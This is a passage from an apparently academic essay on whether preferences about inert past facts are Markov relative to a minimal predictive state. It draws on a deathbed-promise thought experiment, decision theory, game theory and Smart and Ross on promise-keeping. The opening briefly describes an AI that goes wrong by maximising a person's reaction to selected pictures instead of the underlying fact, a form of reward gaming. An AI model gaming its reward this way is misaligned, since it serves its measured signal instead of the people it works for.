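The expected utility U(h) doesn't have this fault as long as the agent's probabilities are correct, because looking away from evidence can't change the average probability of a wrong. An executor who covers his ears on day 1 still has a probability of 0.5 and gets 1.0 instead of 1.3, so he has no reason to do it. The AI goes wrong because it maximises a person's reaction to selected pictures.

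The usual reply is that observations don't determine the latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, trace the general problem to the philosopher W. V. Quine. Two models with completely different internal structures can make the same testable predictions. One model of the executor's situation gives the wrong a probability of 0.9 after a confession. A second model, in which guilty men deny and innocent men confess, gives it 0.1. A third has no variable for the wrong. All three can predict the same observations, so anyone who says the executor should care about "the wrong" has to explain why the first model is the right one.

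Wentworth and Lorell prove when this problem can't arise. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, and each uses a latent variable that makes X₁ and X₂ independent once its value is known. Alice can be certain that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever variable he uses, exactly when hers is also *redundant*, meaning that it can be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately redundant, since it can be estimated from any large enough portion of the gas. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable.

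If X₁ is the past and X₂ the future under some fixed course of action, this result favours the predictive state. The past and the future are independent given that state, so by the same theorem it determines every variable that can be worked out both from the past alone and from the future alone. A wrong that leaves no trace in the future can't be such a variable. It might still be possible to work out the wrong from either of two past observations, such as two old letters, but then it would no longer be latent for anyone who had read one of them.

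However, the theorem concerns what Alice can guarantee against every model Bob might have, and people usually have more in common than their predictions about one case. The executor and his critics know what cheating is from cases that left ledgers, complaints and confessions that someone later checked. Those cases also support the assumption that guilty men confess more often than innocent ones, much as the robot's monitored spills tell it about its unmonitored ones. The reply is more convincing for Wentworth's other example, someone who values the happiness of ghosts, where there may be no fact to be right about. The employee either was cheated or wasn't, even if nobody can now find out which. (Whether it still matters morally is a separate question.)

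*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* takes the sceptical side for the purposes of learning by restricting rewards to what some experiment could reveal. But it also describes a case that this restriction handles badly. A bodyguard robot can save someone from assassins only by blocking the bullets with its own body. After its destruction it observes nothing, so every aftermath is the same predictive state and must have the same reward. The robot then can't prefer a sacrifice that saves the person to one that fails. The essay suggests that the reward could differ between these aftermaths, but the agent would then have no guarantee of learning which actions are best.

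## The case that the result only relabels the distinction

Several difficulties in the previous sections can be fixed by adding one remembered bit to the state. Such a bit made the reward for the switch Markov, a bit for the load would do the same in the corridor, and the executor only needs a bit recording whether he heard a confession. These repairs change the description of the state, but not what the agent wants or how the world behaves. If adding a bit to that description can make a preference Markov, then perhaps being non-Markov was never a fact about the preference.

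### A state for every preference

If the state is the entire history, two histories share a state only if they are identical, so no agent can rank continuations differently after them. Every conditional preference is therefore memoryless over this state, and Rosas and colleagues prove that the state is also sufficient for prediction. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) treats the complete history as the trivial case of a state and uses it to turn any partially observable problem into a fully observable one.

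The promise doesn't need anything so large. State augmentation requires only that the next value of the enlarged state follow from its present value, the latest action and the latest observation. A promise bit meets this requirement. It starts at 0, changes to 1 if the survivor observes "promise", and then stays as it is. Day 2 now has two states instead of one, and both give the same forecasts. The faithful survivor's reward for giving to the hospital is −2 in one state and 3 in the other, which is an ordinary Markov reward.

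When a prediction fails, physicists similarly add variables to the state. Shalizi and Moore give two examples in *What Is a Macrostate?* The first is a particle moving at constant velocity. Its present position doesn't determine its next position, but its last two positions do. If we add velocity to the state, the process becomes Markov. The second is a ferromagnet. We can treat its response to a magnetic field as a function of either all the fields applied to it in the past or the current field and its magnetization. The usual conclusion from the first example is that position alone was a poor choice of state, not that the particle is attached to its past.

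A defender of the minimal predictive state will answer that velocity belongs in the state because it improves the forecast, whereas the promise bit doesn't. That is true. But if anything may go into the state, every preference is Markov, and calling one Markov is as uninformative as Shah's utility functions over trajectories. If only some things may go in, somebody has to choose a rule, and the rule "only what helps to predict" excludes the promise from the start. The proof that no function of the predictive state can register the promise then does little more than restate that rule.

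### Prediction as one purpose among several

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* questions why the rule should mention only prediction. In reinforcement learning, designers define the state without mentioning the reward, then define the reward as a function of the state, so the reward can depend only on what the state includes. The paper traces this asymmetry partly to physics, where the state of a system is the smallest set of variables needed to predict or control it. For a pendulum, the angle and the angular velocity are enough. But this definition reflects the goals of physicists and engineers. Someone crossing a busy road needs a state that includes the pedestrian signal, and someone hailing a taxi needs one that distinguishes free taxis from occupied ones.

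The paper's alternative draws on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century. He held that people class various objects as cups because they all serve for drinking, not because they were already alike. The paper's telic states apply this idea to experience. If you only want to get to the park, every route there belongs to one class. If you also want a coffee on the way, the routes that pass the café form their own class. Telic states group prospects, and the castaway needs to group pasts, but the same argument applies. He can group pasts by what they let him predict or by what they commit him to, and each grouping serves a different purpose.

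Some fields already routinely define the state with payoffs in mind. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) describes what control theorists call an *information state*, a summary of the history that determines the expected reward of each action and the probabilities of the summary's own next value. An agent that keeps an information state can forget everything else without losing any expected reward. For the faithful survivor, the minimal predictive state determines the probabilities of its own next value but not the expected reward of each action. An information state doesn't have to predict observations, although doing so is one way to determine the probabilities of its next value. An agent with no preferences needs only a state with a single value, however complicated its surroundings are.

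Game theorists have a similar concept, the *payoff-relevant* state. In *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, Maskin and Tirole (2001) observe that researchers had usually decided case by case which variables to include in it. They instead derive it from the players' preferences, using a definition meant to capture the principle that "bygones are bygones". A promise that changes which gift the survivor prefers isn't a bygone in this sense. A control theorist or a game theorist would therefore already count the faithful survivor as Markov.

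### Deriving the state from the preference

Haskell does for preferences what computational mechanics does for predictions. His model has a finite number of periods. In each one, a person observes a physical state and decides how much to consume. From the person's ranking of whole life paths, Haskell works out what the person must remember besides the physical state. Two histories h and h′ merge when they meet three conditions:

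1. They end in the same physical state.
2. For every continuation plan f, the person is indifferent between (h, f) and (h′, f).
3. If the same consumption and the same next physical state follow both, the longer histories merge as well.

After the last period, complete histories with the same utility belong to one class, and one can work backwards from there to define the classes for earlier periods. These classes make up the *preference-augmented state*.

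The first condition means that Haskell never simplifies the physical state, even if the person doesn't care about parts of it. An example shows why the third is needed. Suppose a man once secretly swore loyalty to either the Reds or the Blues, who play each other tomorrow with equal chances. A win for his team is worth 1 to him and a defeat −1. Tonight, any plan he makes is worth the same whichever oath he swore, because the gains and losses cancel out on average. Once the Reds have won, the same plan is worth 2 more if he swore loyalty to the Reds than if he swore it to the Blues. If his state had merged the two oaths tonight, he couldn't recover that difference tomorrow.

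Haskell's Proposition 4.15 shows that the preference-augmented state is minimal. For a fixed utility function that represents the person's ranking, consider any rival state that determines the physical state, can update itself, and gives every plan the right utility. Every value of the rival that some history can reach determines the preference-augmented state. If the rival also merges all the histories that Haskell merges, the two states are the same up to a continuous relabelling. To prove that the preference-augmented state can support step-by-step evaluation, Haskell needs a technical assumption about how the person values risk and six axioms, including dynamic consistency. He also warns that a planner may need a larger state if the past affects which options are available as well as how good they are.

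The argument closely parallels the uniqueness theorems for predictive states. This weakens the case for giving prediction special authority, because evaluation, like prediction, has a unique smallest state.

### Comparing lives or comparing rankings

Haskell's second condition compares lives with different pasts. A less demanding rule merges two histories when they have the same minimal predictive state and the agent ranks all lotteries over continuations the same way after both. The formula from the section on the three survivors then implies that the utility after one history is a positive multiple of the utility after the other, plus a constant.

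Maskin and Tirole use nearly the same test in a broad class of games, except that the added term may depend on the other players' current actions. They prove that the coarsest grouping consistent with the players' preferences is unique. Greinecker's *Payoff-Relevant States in Dynamic Games with Infinite Action Spaces* (2009) extends the result to games with infinitely many possible actions.

For a single agent, this rule doesn't need a counterpart to Haskell's third condition. Let t be any next action and observation, and let L and M be lotteries over what follows. Then "t followed by L" and "t followed by M" are also lotteries over continuations. If the agent ranks these two lotteries the same way after two histories today, it will rank L and M the same way tomorrow, after t has followed both histories.

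We can apply Haskell's rule to the promise by replacing the physical state with the minimal predictive state. His axioms concern amounts of consumption, but the merging rule makes sense without them. The table counts the classes of histories on the morning of day 2, when the minimal predictive state has only one class.

| Survivor | Club and hospital after a promise | Club and hospital after no promise | Classes by comparing lives | Classes by comparing rankings |
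|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regretful | −2, 1 | 0, 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Faithful | 0, −2 | 0, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Defiant | 0, 6 | 0, 3 | 2 | 1 |

The counts also differ in the load/unload corridor. An agent that knows where it is has five predictive states, one for each cell. If we compare lives, there are ten classes, because being loaded or empty affects future reward in every cell. If we compare rankings, there are eight. In the three middle cells, a loaded agent wants to go right and an empty one wants to go left. At either end, the same move leaves both agents in the same situation, so they rank their options the same way.

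Neither count is a mistake, because judging how well a life has gone can take more memory than choosing what to do next.

### What renaming leaves unchanged

We have to choose what to call the state before we can ask whether a preference is Markov, but we can compare the two groupings of histories without making that choice. Let E be the minimal predictive state. Let P be the *preference state*, the coarsest grouping of histories that keeps every distinction the preference makes under whichever rule we have adopted. Histories can be in the same class of P even if they are in different classes of E. Either some class of E contains histories from more than one class of P, or none does.

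Once the observations, the dynamics and the preference are fixed, a change of vocabulary can't affect the answer. Suppose we call E together with the promise bit the "state", and E alone the "forecast". The faithful survivor's preference is now Markov, but two histories with the same forecast still lead him to want different things. If he keeps only the forecast, he still earns 1 less on average.

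The same reasoning applies to the particle. The relabelling view is right that adding velocity and adding a promise bit are both augmentations. But anyone who wants to forecast the particle's position needs its velocity, whatever else they want, while only some people need the promise bit. We are free to choose the task, but the facts it requires don't depend on what we call them.

### The extra memory

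The gap between the two groupings can also be measured in bits. It is the uncertainty about the preference state that remains once the predictive state is known:

H(P | E) = H(E, P) − H(E).

H(E, P) is the memory needed to keep both, and H(E) is the memory needed for prediction alone, which is zero on the morning of day 2. If we compare rankings, only the faithful survivor needs one extra bit, but if we compare lives, all three need one.

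The amount of extra information doesn't depend on which fact the agent chooses to remember. The faithful survivor could remember that he made a promise, that the club has a claim on the money, or that giving to the hospital would now be worth −2 to him. Shalizi and Moore prove a result that covers this. Whenever one grouping refines another, there is a smallest set of extra labels that turns the coarser one into the finer one. There are usually many such sets, but they all add the same amount of information once the coarser grouping is known. With an ideal gas, for example, someone who knows the pressure and volume can complete the description with either the temperature or the number of molecules.

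The number of bits does depend on the probabilities. If promises had a probability of 1/10 instead of 1/2, the faithful survivor would need only about 0.47 bits on average. The number can also depend on what the agent does. An agent that keeps crossing the corridor always arrives empty at the left end and loaded at the right, so at either end it can tell from its position whether it is loaded. It spends three quarters of its time in the middle cells, where it is loaded half the time, so it needs 0.75 extra bits on average. An agent that settles at one end eventually needs none. But whether the number is zero doesn't vary, as long as every history has some chance of occurring.

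A more serious limitation is that bits of memory don't measure how much the agent cares. If the faithful survivor's penalty for breaking his promise is 2.99, the hospital is worth 0.01 more than the club after a promise, so he always gives to the hospital and needs no extra memory. If the penalty is 3.01, the hospital is worth 0.01 less and he needs a whole bit, although forgetting the promise would lower his average payoff by only 0.005. Maskin and Tirole acknowledge the same discontinuity in their definition, where a past event is either payoff-relevant or not. They prove that a small change in payoffs usually leaves the game with an equilibrium close to the original one, so behaviour need not change abruptly even when the grouping does. For a single agent, the simplest precaution is to look at how much forgetting would lower the average payoff, as well as the number of bits.

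### Changing what counts as an observation

Suppose the survivor has a notebook that lists all his promises, and he can open it on day 2 before he gives the money away. Like the library's register of readings, the notebook brings the past fact into the predictive state. E now holds one bit, P adds nothing to it, and the faithful survivor's preference is Markov, although he wants the same thing as before. Something has to store the bit in either case, but the measure counts it as extra only when it is in his head.

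If we counted recalling something as an observation, the extra memory would be zero for every fact the agent could recall. Concern for recorded facts would then always be Markov, and the first view would no longer imply anything about people with good memories. A great deal therefore depends on how we distinguish remembering from observing, and none of the theorems specifies how to do that.

Shalizi and Moore face the same problem in physics. They ask whether a macrostate, such as the pressure and volume of a gas, is an objective feature of the gas or a reflection of what its observers don't know, and they answer that it is both. Observers choose some variables because they can measure them and find them interesting. The dynamics alone then determine which histories are predictively equivalent, and therefore whether the observers need to add variables or can drop some. A fluid has one set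 of predictive states for someone who measures its density at every point and another for someone who measures only totals, and neither set is more objective. Shalizi and Moore write that every question we ask has a definite answer, "but Nature has no preferred questions". Similarly, once we decide whether the faithful survivor's notebook is part of him or part of the world, there is a definite answer to whether he needs an extra bit.

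This freedom has limits in practice. An engineer can usually tell a robot's sensors from its memory, and the distinction matters because the two can fail separately. But the distinction describes how someone built the robot, not the robot's preferences.

### When two descriptions of a goal mean the same

Abel and Ho borrow a distinction from linguistics that helps separate the notation from the preference. A sentence has a form and a meaning, and two sentences with different forms can mean the same thing. They treat rewards as the form of a goal and preferences as its meaning.

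One of their examples is *reward shaping*, which adds intermediate rewards to encourage progress towards a distant goal. A runner training for a marathon might reward herself for beating the previous day's time. Unless she also penalises herself for getting slower, she can earn the most reward by repeatedly slowing down and then improving. The added rewards are guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged only if each state is assigned a number and the reward at each step is the next state's number minus the current state's. These differences mostly cancel when added up from start to finish.

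Shaping can make a Markov preference look non-Markov. Suppose a survivor doesn't care about promises and values a gift to the club at 0 and one to the hospital at 3. If shaping assigns −2 to the state "promise" and 0 to all the others, he loses 2 when he makes a promise and gets it back on day 2, whatever he does. On day 2, a gift to the club then earns him 2 if he promised and 0 if he didn't, and a gift to the hospital earns him 5 or 3. Because the same gift earns different amounts, this reward isn't a function of the minimal predictive state. But the totals are still 0 for the club and 3 for the hospital with or without a promise, and he still doesn't care about promises.

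To that extent the relabelling view is correct. A reward function can be non-Markov merely because of how someone wrote it down. That doesn't affect the test that compares P with E, because the test uses the preference instead of the reward function, and both rules put this man's two histories in one class.

What counts as the same preference is less clear. Abel and Ho expect the question of what goals represent to have several reasonable answers. The table compares each of the three survivors with the man who doesn't care about promises.

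| What the meaning consists of | Regretful | Defiant | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings of continuations after each history | same | same | different |
| Ranking of policies before day 1 | same | different | different |
| Ranking of whole lives | different | different | different |

A policy here specifies in advance what to do if there is a promise and what to do if there isn't. The defiant survivor's instructions to the lawyer showed that he would rather give to the hospital only if there is a promise than only if there isn't. The man who doesn't care is indifferent between these two policies. The regretful survivor values every policy at 1 less than that man does, so he ranks them the same way. Abel and Ho mainly discuss the middle reading, in which a reward means a preference between policies, but they present it as one option among many.

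Choosing between the first reading and the last also means choosing whether to compare rankings or lives. Whether the regretful survivor has a Markov preference therefore depends partly on what "preference" means. His preference state is finer than the predictive state if his regret is part of what he prefers, but not if preferences consist only of dispositions to choose from now on.

### How much objectivity remains

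If two people agree on what the agent observes, how the world behaves, and what counts as the same preference, they can't reasonably disagree about whether the preference makes distinctions that the predictive state lacks. One may call the preference non-Markov and the other may call it Markov over a larger state, but they will design the same memory for the agent. Reward-predictive representations are one such design, and they work equally well under either description.

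This conclusion is weaker than the first view. It makes "non-Markov" a relation between a preference and a way of observing the world, so the faithful survivor's preference can stop being non-Markov when the survivor acquires a notebook. But the distinction is as objective as the minimal predictive state, which also changes with the agent's interface. That is enough to refute the claim that the distinction is only verbal, because an agent with too little memory will make worse choices by its own standards.

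The comparison also works in both directions, which supports the relabelling view. Suppose the faithful survivor also sees a barometer on day 1. It reads high or low with equal probability, independently of the promise, and shows whether it will rain after he has given the money away. He doesn't care about rain. The predictive state now holds one bit, for the barometer, and the preference state holds one bit, for the promise. Neither state contains the other's bit, so H(P | E) and H(E | P) are both one bit. He needs to remember only the promise to choose well, and only the barometer to forecast well. His preference depends on something his forecasts ignore, and his forecasts depend on something his preference ignores. Only the first dependence has a technical name, and nothing in the mathematics makes it more important than the second.

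## Whether a past fact stays inert once someone acts on it

The promise is inert in the two-day model because it doesn't change what follows from either gift, though it does affect which gift the faithful survivor makes. It therefore helps to predict the future only if we are also predicting the survivor's own behaviour.

### The environment alone, or the agent as well

Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish several ways to group histories by what they predict. Equivalence for the *environment* is ordinary predictive equivalence, which has to hold under every possible sequence of actions. Two histories are *jointly* equivalent if

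P(**a**, **o** | h) = P(**a**, **o** | h′)

for every string of future actions **a** and accompanying observations **o**. This formula has no "do", because the actions are now among the things to predict.

The ε-transducer uses the first grouping, and "inert" has so far meant inert by that standard. The second grouping also requires knowing the agent's policy, which Barnett and Crutchfield avoid by conditioning on future inputs. Rosas and colleagues leave the agent out for a practical reason, because they want a simulated world for testing any AI agent, however it behaves.

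The two standards are closely related. If π(a | h) is the probability that the agent takes action a after history h, then for a single remaining action

P(a, o | h) = π(a | h) P(o | h, do(a)).

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which concerns agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, splits predictions in the same way, into a "self-model" and an "environment model". If h and h′ share a minimal predictive state, the environment model is the same for both, so the joint predictions can differ only if the self-model does. The same argument applies to each step of a longer future. A fact that is inert for the environment is therefore jointly inert exactly when it makes no difference to what the agent will do in any future that could occur. Baltieri and colleagues don't discuss preferences or state this result, but it follows from their definitions.

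Their main example happens to contain a fact of this kind. The environment has a hidden bit. The action "reset" replaces the bit with a fair coin toss, and "hold" leaves it alone. After each action, the agent gets a reading of the bit that is wrong with a fixed probability below 1/2. The agent resets, holds, holds once more if the reading after the first hold is 1, and then repeats the cycle.

If the first two readings are 1 then 0, or 0 then 1, the evidence cancels out and the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The order of the readings is therefore inert for the environment. But the agent resets after 1 then 0 and holds after 0 then 1, so anyone predicting its next action has to remember the order.

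The joint grouping can also discard facts that the environment's grouping must keep. Over a long run of holds, an observer can become more and more certain of the hidden bit, and each degree of certainty gives a different forecast, so the environment has infinitely many predictive states. This agent never holds more than twice in a row, and five joint states are enough. For example, when it is about to reset, what it has learned about the bit no longer matters. The note in the bottle is a simpler case. If the survivor always gives to the club, no newspaper will ever expose him, so the promise is jointly inert even though the environment's state must include it.

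### A stranger who overheard the promise

Suppose a stranger saw and heard everything on day 1, knows the survivor's policy, and can't communicate with him. (If he could question her, her answer would be a future observation that depends on the promise, and the promise would no longer be inert for him.)

If he is the faithful survivor, she can predict from "promise" that a letter will arrive and from "no promise" that a ward will open, so she needs two predictive states. If he is the regretful survivor, he gives to the hospital either way, so she needs only one. The environment has one state in both cases.

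The stranger may be able to use this knowledge even if she doesn't care about promises. Suppose she is the club's treasurer and can book a hall for a celebration, which is worth 1 to her if the gift arrives and −1 if it doesn't. With the faithful survivor, she can average 0.5 by booking the hall only when she has overheard a promise. If she forgets what she overheard, she averages 0 whatever she does. She cares only about future observations, so her preference is Markov relative to her own minimal predictive state. That state includes the promise because her environment includes the survivor.

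Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, study how one agent can plan when the policies of all the other agents are fixed. They prove that it can use a smaller model of its own surroundings without losing any value, provided that it remembers the parts of its history that help predict how the rest of the world will affect it. A waiter, for example, may need to know how long the cook will take but not how the cook prepares the food. The treasurer can likewise ignore the survivor's reasons as long as she remembers the promise. The promise is therefore predictive for her even though it is inert for the survivor, and neither of them has made a mistake.

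### When behaviour doesn't match concern

A past fact can stay inert for an onlooker even when someone's concern for it interacts with his choices, and it can become predictive even when the concern is separable, although these cases suggest the opposite.

A concern about the past can change how someone ranks his options without changing what he does. Suppose the survivor can also give the money to a library. With or without a promise, the hospital is worth 3 to him and the library 1. The club is worth 2 after a promise and 0 without one. The promise reverses his ranking of the club and the library, so his preference isn't memoryless. But he gives to the hospital either way, so the stranger needs only one state to model his behaviour. Zeng and Doshi (2014), in *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, use this kind of equivalence to save computation.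 An agent planning around someone else can merge all models of that person that predict the same behaviour, even if their preferences differ, because only the behaviour affects the agent's best plan.

The behaviour has to match over the whole future, not just at the next step. If the survivor spends day 2 sailing home and gives the money away on day 3, he does the same thing on day 2 whether or not he made a promise. Zeng and Doshi also study a coarser grouping that merges models whenever they prescribe the same next action. This saves more computation but is in general only an approximation, and here it would leave the treasurer unable to predict the gift.

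Ties cause a different problem. Suppose a legal fee of 3 makes the hospital worth as much as the club to the regretful survivor, whether or not he promised. He may break the tie by giving to the club if he promised and to the hospital if he didn't. Each choice is optimal, and his regret is still separable, but the promise now predicts the gift. A man who didn't care about promises could break ties the same way. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) avoids this by assuming that an agent picks each of its best actions with equal probability, so the promise would make no difference.

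A tie can also hide a concern. If the faithful survivor's penalty for breaking a promise were exactly 3, he would be indifferent after a promise and prefer the hospital otherwise. If he settled every tie in the hospital's favour, nobody could tell that he cared about the promise. His concern would show if he followed what *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) calls a "maximally supportive" policy, which gives every optimal action some chance of being chosen.

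Finally, people don't always choose the better option. A common model of this is the *Boltzmann-rational* agent, which is more likely to choose an option the better it is. Its odds of giving to the hospital rather than the club are e^(βd) to 1, where d is how much more the hospital is worth than the club and β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. The table applies this to the three survivors, with β = 1.

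| Survivor | Chance of hospital after a promise | Chance of hospital after no promise | States the stranger needs | States if he always chose the better gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regretful | 0.953 | 0.953 | 1 | 1 |
| Faithful | 0.119 | 0.953 | 2 | 2 |
| Defiant | 0.998 | 0.953 | 2 | 1 |

The defiant survivor's preference is memoryless, because a promise only doubles what is at stake. But he makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. He gives to the club by accident about one time in 20 without a promise and one time in 400 with a promise, so the promise helps to predict whether he gives.

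The regretful survivor stays hidden because his regret lowers the value of both gifts equally, and only the gap between them affects his choice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* contains a theorem that makes this exact. The behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational agent determines its reward except for two kinds of change. One is reward shaping that gives each state a number and pays out the differences. The other moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. With the promise bit added to the state, the regretful survivor's reward and that of a man without regrets differ only in these two ways. No record of their gifts, however long, could tell the two men apart. (An earlier choice, such as whether to move down the beach to avoid being asked, could.)

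The neat rule therefore survives only in a narrower form. If someone's choices depend only on the gaps in value between his options, and he doesn't use the past fact to settle ties, then a separable concern won't make that fact predictive once it is in the past. Inferring the concern from behaviour is less safe. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the relationship between human preferences and behaviour is far more complicated than these standard models, and that a wrong model may lead to wrong conclusions about what someone wants. The treasurer doesn't have this problem when she books the hall, since she only needs to know what the survivor does.

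### If the survivor forgets as well

Suppose the survivor loses all memory of day 1 before he gives the money away. He knows there is a probability of 1/2 that he made a promise, but he cannot find out whether he did from anything he can observe. If he is the faithful survivor, his best choice is to give to the hospital, which is worth 0.5 on average. More generally, if the probability of a promise is p, giving to the hospital is worth 3 − 5p on average, and he should switch to the club once p exceeds 0.6.

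The stranger still remembers the promise, but it no longer helps her predict anything. The promise is now inert by both standards. It could influence the gift only through the survivor's memory, and it can no longer do so.

A survivor with a perfect memory faces the same limit if he wants his gift to reveal nothing about the promise. If he keeps his promises and otherwise gives to the hospital, someone who knows this policy but wasn't there on day 1 can tell from the letter that there was a promise. To keep the secret from that person, he has to act the same way whether or not there was a promise. His best option is then to give to the hospital every time, even when there was a promise, for an average of 0.5.

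One way to interpret the effect of forgetting is that the survivor's memory was part of the state of the world all along. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* defines a state, from one agent's point of view, as the physical surroundings together with a model of the other agent. That model includes everything the other agent has observed and a rule that turns those observations into actions. If the state of the island includes the survivor's memory, he keeps his promise in response to what is in his memory on day 2. Nobody can act on a past fact that has left no trace in the present, and he seemed non-Markov only because we left his memory out of the state.

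This explains well how he can act on the promise, but it explains less convincingly what he cares about. Suppose a fever leaves him with a vivid memory of a promise he never made. He gives the money to the club, which is worth 0 to him, when giving it to the hospital would have been worth 3. If he found out, he would think he had made a mistake. His memory and surroundings may be the same as after a real promise, yet a gift to the hospital is worth 3 to him if he never promised and −2 if he did. So its value to him isn't a function of the present state, even when that state includes his memory. The survivor who forgot shows the same thing. He would give up as much as 1, the value of remembering, for a reliable reminder, and he couldn't want one if the promise had stopped mattering to him when he forgot it.

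The other reading is that the joint state includes the promise only because the survivor cares about it. If the faithful survivor became the regretful one, while the island, the money and the laws of nature stayed the same, the stranger's two states would become one. The survivor's preference determines his policy, and his policy determines which facts are predictive. A defender of the minimal predictive state who adopts the joint standard therefore gives up that state's main attraction, that its definition didn't depend on anyone's preferences, and concedes the relabelling view's main point.

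We also can't use the joint standard to criticise any agent. By definition, jointly equivalent histories give the same probabilities to the agent's next action, so every policy is a function of the joint state. Calling a policy Markov in this sense is therefore as uninformative as calling it Markov relative to the whole history. We can still learn something about the agent from the number of joint states, as we did with the treasurer.

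The defender does better to keep the environment's standard and accept that the faithful survivor's preference is non-Markov relative to it, whether or not anyone can predict him. An independent reason to use that standard for decisions is that someone choosing between two gifts needs to know what would follow from each, including the one he will turn down.

Baltieri and colleagues define a model of the environment that lacks this information. Their *support-restricted* model keeps only the actions that the agent has some chance of taking and returns a failure symbol for any other action. They prove that the joint states determine this model completely. For the faithful survivor after a promise, a gift to the hospital returns the failure symbol instead of a new ward, so he can't use the model to find out what he would give up by keeping his promise. The model also has separate states for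 "promise" and "no promise", because a different gift returns the failure symbol in each. But if he had even a tiny chance of making either gift after either history, neither gift would return the symbol, and the two states would merge.

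## Whether facts without remaining effects are worth caring about

The theorems show which preferences need more memory than prediction does, but that is not a reason to abandon those preferences. Requiring an agent's preferences to depend only on the minimal predictive state amounts to claiming that a past fact can't matter to a choice once it makes no difference to future observations. Philosophers were debating this kind of claim about what can matter long before anyone defined that state.

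### The case for the hospital

Smart is an "extreme utilitarian", someone who judges each act by its own consequences. He argues for giving the money to the hospital because it can do more good with it than the jockey club can. Breaking a promise usually makes people trust promises less, but a secret breach can't have that effect. The only remaining consideration against the breach is that it would slightly weaken the survivor's habit of keeping promises. Smart is fairly sure that he would keep the promise himself, but he regards this as a fact about his habits, not as a reason to keep it.

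On this view, "keep your promises" is only a rule of thumb. Smart imagines sailors with an almanac that gives the right position 99% of the time. A navigator in a hurry should use it, but one who has worked out the position directly, and is sure of the result, would be foolish to follow the almanac when the two disagree. Smart calls it "superstitious rule-worship" to keep a rule when we know that breaking it would do more good. He is arguing against *restricted* utilitarianism, the view that we should judge acts by rules and rules by the consequences of adopting them.

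Smart thinks that if a note in a bottle washed ashore and exposed the survivor, it would be rational for others to condemn him, even though he had done the right thing. To explain this, Smart imagines someone who saves a drowning man near Berchtesgaden in 1938 and turns out to have saved Hitler. By Smart's standard the rescue was wrong, but we should still praise the rescuer, because praise encourages people to save lives and most lives are worth saving. Praise and blame are separate acts with their own consequences. Condemning the survivor would protect the practice of promising, so Smart can accept that almost everyone should condemn him without accepting that he did wrong.

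A survivor who follows Smart has a memoryless preference, because the promise doesn't change how much good either gift will do. But utilitarians can still care about inert facts. Someone who adds up all the happiness and misery there has ever been may think a forgotten famine made the history of the world worse. The famine lowers the total by the same amount whatever anyone does now, so this concern is separable, and on Smart's view the famine can't change what one should do.

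### A promise that binds because someone made it

The philosopher W. D. Ross defends the opposite view in his lecture *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises*. He thinks a breach is wrong because of its "intrinsic nature as a breach of promise", whatever its results. A breach may even help the practice of promising. Ross believes that when Germany violated Belgian neutrality in 1914, impartial observers became more convinced that states should observe treaties.

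Ross thinks that a promise creates a *prima facie* duty, which counts in favour of an act but can give way to a stronger duty. He suggests that our duty to provide a benefit is n times as strong if we have promised it, where n is always greater than 1 and much greater for a very explicit promise. On this view, we should keep a promise unless the alternative would do more than n times as much good.

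Suppose n is 2 and the money would do 4 units of good at the club and 7 at the hospital. The promised gift counts as 8, so the survivor should give to the club. If the hospital could do 10 units of good, he should break his promise. Smart would send the money to the hospital in both cases. He and Ross may agree about what to do when the hospital's need is great enough, but they disagree about whether the promise counts at all.

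An agent who ranks gifts by Ross's rule has an interacting concern. With the first set of numbers, the hospital is better by 3 if no promise was made, but worse by 1 if one was. Ross's n can reverse the ranking because, unlike the defiant survivor's multiplier, it applies only to the promised gift.

Ross was replying to W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, who tried to explain the duty to keep promises by the consequences of keeping or breaking them. Suppose that keeping a promise would bring the promisee 1,000 units of good and breaking it would bring someone else 1,002. If the promisee's pleasure at a kept promise and disappointment at a broken one each count for more than one unit, together they outweigh the 2-unit difference, and keeping the promise is better. Ross accepts that disappointment counts, but he doesn't think the duty comes from it.

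Ross separates the two with a case much like Smart's. A dying man entrusts his property to someone who promises to pass it on to a third person. The third person knows nothing about this, and the promiser believes that the dead know nothing of the living. Breaking the promise would therefore disappoint nobody and weaken nobody's trust in promises. The promiser might worry about damaging his own character, but Ross argues that a utilitarian can't rely on this. If the property could do more good elsewhere, keeping the promise is worse by utilitarian standards than breaking it, and would do more harm to his character. Yet honest people would regard breaking it as "an outrageous breach of trust".

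Smart can reply that his theory would lead us to expect this reaction. People learn to condemn broken promises because the condemnation is useful, and they keep condemning them even in the rare cases where the breach does no harm. He refuses to treat the ordinary moral consciousness as evidence because it contains so much superstition and confusion, as letters to newspapers about capital punishment show.

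Ross's best answer is that we don't follow promises as blindly as Smart's sailors might follow their almanac. Suppose one musician has promised to put a new string on another's violin before five o'clock, but at a quarter to five the owner is clearly dying. Ross agrees that the promise no longer binds, because both men assumed that the owner would be able to play. He also thinks that a promise to a dead person lapses if we become convinced that they would no longer want us to keep it. A utilitarian counts only what is likely to happen, so what a dead person would have wanted is irrelevant to them. This is some evidence that people respond to their relationship with the promisee rather than to a rule, although subtle learned habits could also explain it.

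The charge of rule-worship doesn't apply to Ross, because he never defended keeping promises on the ground that it is usually beneficial. Against Ross, Smart has only his conviction that we should care about happiness and misery, and that attitudes for or against anything else "smack of superstition". He admits that he cannot persuade people whose ultimate attitudes differ from his. Neither man appeals to prediction, so neither gives the predictive state any special authority.

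### Promises as assurances

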